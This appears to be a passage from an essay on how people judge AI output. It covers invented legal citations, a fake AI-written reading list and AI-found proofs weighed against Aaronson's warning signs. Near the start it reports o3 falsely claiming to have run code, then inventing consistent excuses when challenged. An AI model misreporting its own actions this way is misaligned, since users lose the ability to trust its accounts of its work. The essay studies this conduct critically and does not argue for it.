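A reader can reject a language model's claim to have used its own MacBook without checking the results, because a language model doesn't own a laptop. But the reader needs to know something about the system. Many chatbots can run code on their company's servers, so a claim just to have run a Python program is often true and would have been much harder to doubt.

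Questioning the model led to more false claims. In one conversation, o3 gave a large number that it claimed to have tested and found to be prime. When the user pointed out that it wasn't prime, o3 said it had made a mistake in copying the number. Asked for the original, it said the number had been lost when the program closed. These excuses are consistent with each other, and both describe things that happen to people who really do run programs. But the number had factors other than 1 and itself, which was already enough to show that it wasn't prime. Transluce was looking for this behaviour, so its examples don't show how often ordinary users encountered it.

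### Citations that look like law

Lawyers have missed the same kind of invented reference that Rudge noticed. In 2023 a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, now keeps a database of such cases. It contained 2,334 by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

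Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. An entry may record only a warning. The legal-data company Vaquill analysed the database in October, when it held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. Cases involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and there were already 361 for 2026.

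In nearly every entry, the person who filed the document missed the error and someone else, usually the judge or the other side, caught it later. The database doesn't include errors that nobody caught. As Vaquill points out, nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged, so the database can't give a rate.

Invented citations fit what a lawyer already knows partly because real ones have a regular form. A citation consists of the parties' names, a volume and page number, a court and a year, and a language model can fill these in easily. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million on record. No lawyer knows more than a tiny fraction of those, so never having heard of a case is almost no evidence that it was invented. The invented case also supports the argument the lawyer wants to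 make, and Abendroth and Richter found that people are most likely to accept a false claim in that situation.

Seniority doesn't prevent this. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a November 2026 *Guardian* report that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited a non-existent case in the High Court, apparently from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Lee (2026), who compiles a separate British list, reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that it had reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases a week earlier.

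The problem may be shrinking. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, and thinks the total is small, "all things considered". The latest figures could still rise as more decisions come to light, but if the 19 percent fall between the first and third quarters held, it would be good news.

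It would be less good if the remaining errors were simply harder to see. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models, when writing legal briefs, sometimes gave up points that their client had no need to concede, or relied on decisions that a later court had set aside. These briefs cite real cases and can read like ordinary legal writing. Hicks matches each kind of mistake with a check that would catch it:

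| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Looking up the citation |
| The case exists but doesn't support the point | Reading the case carefully |
| A later court overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks later rulings |
| The argument hurts the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

The checks take more work further down the table. A quick lookup could remove almost all the invented cases. A database of invented cases would then shrink, but the mistakes in the last row would continue as before.

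### Books that readers had no reason to know

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* distributed a summer supplement with a list of 15 books to read. The first ten books didn't exist. According to Axios' *Chicago paper's "reading list" full of fake, likely AI-generated titles* (2025), the first real one was the eleventh, Françoise Sagan's *Bonjour Tristesse*.

All the authors were real, and the invented books suited them. One was *Tidewater*, a multigenerational novel attributed to Isabel Allende. BroBible's *Chicago Newspaper Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List* describes another, *The Last Algorithm*, in which a programmer discovers that an AI has become conscious. The list attributed it to Andy Weir, who writes science fiction about technical problems. Readers also use lists like this to find books they haven't heard of, so they expect unfamiliar titles,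 and Rudge's reason for doubt wouldn't have helped them.

The supplement reached print without anyone checking the list. Its writer, Marco Buscaglia, admitted in 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* that he had used AI and had not checked the results: "I can't believe I missed it because it's so obvious." The newspaper's owner had licensed the section from another company, King Features, and relied on that company to check it. According to Willison (2025), the owner explained that it did not review such inserts itself.

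The case is therefore weak evidence that the titles would have fooled an attentive editor, but there is better evidence that they fooled readers. 404 Media later spoke to a reference librarian whose patrons had been asking for the same invented books by real authors. The errors came to light after someone posted a photograph of the list online, where writers and readers saw it. Only one of a newspaper's many readers needs to know an author's work well for an invented title to be noticed, whereas an answer in a private chat has only one reader.

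### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In all of these cases the AI was wrong. True claims that people reject are harder to find, because someone who dismisses a claim may never learn that it was true. Mathematics is a good place to look for them. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson remarked in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008), the truth comes out sooner or later, and people can then see how well their rules of thumb worked.

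On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a list of conditions on n yes-or-no variables, each condition involving at most three variables, and asks whether any combination of answers meets them all. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps, which is over a million for 20 variables and over a trillion for 40.

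Methods better than trying everything were already known for 3-SAT. In *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, Williams considers whether the exponent can be reduced indefinitely, so that 3-SAT takes only 2^(εn) steps for every ε above zero, however small. The hypothesis was that it can't. Williams also describes a stronger hypothesis, which is roughly that as the conditions involve more variables, the best possible method gets arbitrarily close to trying everything.

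In 2018, the complexity theorist Ryan Williams published his own odds on the main open questions in the field. Seto reproduces them in *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*. The table shows four that are relevant to this result. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that computers can't quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

| Statement | Williams's estimate that it is true | What is now known |
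|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | 80% | Still open |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 70% | False |
| Strong version | 25% | False |
| Strong version, for proofs that no solution exists | 15% | False |

Given these odds, the refutation was only moderately surprising. Someone who gives each of many conjectures a 70 percent chance of being true should expect about three in ten to be false. Williams had also correctly expected both stronger versions to fail. He wrote that his numbers weren't rigorous and that the comparisons between them mattered more. Even so, by these odds, at least one leading expert would have been wrong to dismiss the result because of its conclusion.

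The odds also have an awkward consequence. If P equals NP, then the Exponential Time Hypothesis has to be false, so the 30 percent that Williams gave to its being false must include the 20 percent he gave to P = NP. After the refutation, Bayes' rule raises the probability that P = NP to

20% ÷ 30% = 67%.

Williams did not draw this conclusion, and the new algorithm doesn't show that P = NP. Anyone who finds 67 percent absurd has to change one of the original probabilities. For example, if the hypothesis stays at 70 percent, one would have to start at 6 percent to end up at 20 percent after the refutation. A surprising true result can therefore reveal that someone's earlier probabilities did not fit together well.

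### How people came to accept the refutation

Nobody could confirm the result by running the algorithm, because the hypothesis is about what happens as n grows without limit. A method that eventually beats 2^(εn) might do so only for puzzles far too large to try, so its running time has to be proved.

OpenAI published its proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An internal Claude model had found another algorithm, which Anthropic also published with a Lean proof in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Less than four weeks after the announcement, a blogger with a doctorate in physics outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026).

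Mathematicians did not have to wait for this before accepting the result, because the computer check let them trust parts that nobody had yet understood. One label on the page for Anthropic's paper states that AI wrote most of the text, and another states that people understand "some parts".

People still had one job, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* the day after the announcement. They had to confirm that the formal statement meant what it should. Suppose the Lean version had defined "running time" in a way that left out the slowest part of the algorithm. Every step of the proof could then be valid and the theorem true, but it wouldn't refute the hypothesis. To rule this out, an expert compares a few definitions with what the field has always meant by those words. This is a check against background knowledge, but it involves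 reading far less text than the full proof.

### Ten signs that a proof is wrong

In 2008, people asked Aaronson about a paper with a claimed fast method for telling whether two networks have the same structure, a problem called graph isomorphism. He hadn't read it and said it didn't cross his threshold of plausibility. Three readers of his blog replied that the paper looked good, but the claim turned out to be wrong.

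He then asked how to decide, in ten minutes or less, whether a solution to a famous problem is worth reading. Somebody who is too strict might dismiss a genius, and somebody who is too lenient would spend a lifetime correcting cranks. He proposed ten signs that a claimed breakthrough is wrong:

1. The authors don't use TeX, the standard typesetting program for mathematics.
2. They don't understand the question.
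3. Their method seems to prove something much stronger, and perhaps false, which they never discuss.
4. It conflicts with a known impossibility result that they never mention.
5. They start with firm claims and end with hedged ones.
6. They go straight into technicalities without a new idea.
7. They don't build on earlier work.
8. They spend a lot of space on standard material.
9. They dwell on the practical or philosophical importance of the result.
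10. Their techniques seem too weak for the problem.

Aaronson calls the last sign the hardest to apply but often decisive. He compares it to being driven around Boston blindfolded for twenty minutes and then told you are in Beijing. You can see Chinese signs and pagoda roofs, but you never crossed an ocean, so you are probably in Chinatown.

Several of the signs pick out authors who don't write like professional mathematicians. Aaronson estimated that typesetting alone caught at least 60 percent of wrong breakthroughs, with few false alarms (he named the physicist David Deutsch and the computer scientist Lov Grover, and a commenter added the topologist Cliff Taubes). These signs are nearly useless against an AI. Anthropic's paper would pass, since it lists 92 references and has a three-sentence abstract with nothing about philosophy, but a false proof from the same model would probably look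 just as professional. A reader who relied on these signs would be judging style, like the raters who took fluent explanations for accurate ones.

Aaronson's signs about mathematical content could have made a careful reader suspicious of the true result. Anthropic's algorithm counts all the solutions to a 3-SAT puzzle, which is harder than finding out whether one exists, so a reader might think the method proves too much. But the abstract states openly that the algorithm counts solutions, and Aaronson's sign applies to authors who never discuss the stronger result.

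Known impossibility results don't rule out the new algorithm, though the refutation might also seem to conflict with them. Many published theorems have the form "no algorithm can solve this problem faster, unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false", which leaves open that the hypothesis is false. But someone who had worked with these theorems for years might have stopped noticing the condition. Aaronson writes that proving an unconditional impossibility result once saved him time, because he could reject papers that violated it without reading them. Using the same shortcut with a conditional result would have led him to reject a correct paper.

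Whether the techniques seem too weak depends on who is reading. The comments under Aaronson's post include an argument about an earlier surprise, a paper that gave a fast and certain method for testing whether a number is prime. One commenter said that the paper lacked a new idea, ignored earlier work and used weak techniques. Aaronson disagreed on all three points. He saw a big new idea in it that people had only recently had reason to try, and it drew on substantial results in number theory. The result is true, so the signs gave a false alarm as the commenter judged them, but not as Aaronson did.

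The simpler refutations from October might also have looked that way to someone who came across one without knowing the background. A short solution to a problem that experts have studied for decades fits the last warning sign.

Aaronson meant the list to help a busy person decide what to read. He says that a paper can fail some of the tests and be correct, or pass all ten and be wrong. Since most claimed solutions to famous problems are wrong, even a test that wrongly flags many of the correct ones will save a lot of time. But readers will also dismiss some of the rare correct proofs, and this problem grows as AI systems produce more of them.

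### When checking takes less time than doubting

Two other conjectures were disproved in 2026, both outside the area that Williams gave odds for. The best evidence of what mathematicians expected is how long the conjectures had gone without being disproved.

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. For points on a suitable square grid, the number of such pairs grows a little faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026), from the news site The Decoder, reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

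A drawing of one clever arrangement could not have refuted Erdős's conjecture, because the conjecture is about how the number grows as points are added. People had to read a proof that covers larger and larger sets of points, and a reader with only ten minutes would have needed something like Aaronson's signs to judge it.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps made of polynomials, such as the one that sends the point (x, y) to (x + y², y). The map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point, and for the first map it equals 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

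By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which also makes the conjecture false in every higher dimension. To check such a counterexample, one multiplies out the determinant to confirm that it is constant, then finds two points that the map sends to the same place, which shows that the map can't be undone. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

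A message containing only this counterexample would look terrible by Aaronson's signs, because it would consist of some polynomials, with no references, no discussion of earlier attempts and no visible idea. The conjecture was also notorious for faulty proofs, so experts had good reason to ignore unsolicited mail about it. But a computer algebra program can check the counterexample faster than a person can read the list of signs, so nobody needed the signs as a substitute for verification.

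None of the faulty proofs could have been repaired, because they were all attempts to prove something false. People can take a long record of failure as a sign that a problem is hard or as weak evidence that the statement is false. Most seem to have taken it as a sign that the problem was hard.

### A true conjecture still needs a proof

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about the distribution of prime numbers. Unlike the other three conjectures, it turned out to be true, as most experts had expected. Computers had confirmed its predictions in trillions of cases, and many other mathematical results depended on it.

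On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about 197 days to read at one line per second without sleep. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein later confirmed this with separate computer checks, which also covered a 76,000-line version.

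The hypothesis's plausibility was no evidence that this proof was right. Every failed attempt to prove it since 1859 had the same plausible conclusion, so a reader who accepted proofs because their conclusions fitted would have accepted all of those too. Readers who welcomed the conclusion could have been careless in checking a bad proof, whereas with the Exponential Time Hypothesis an unexpected conclusion could have put them off a valid one. Lean checks each step in the same way whichever conclusion the mathematicians hope for.
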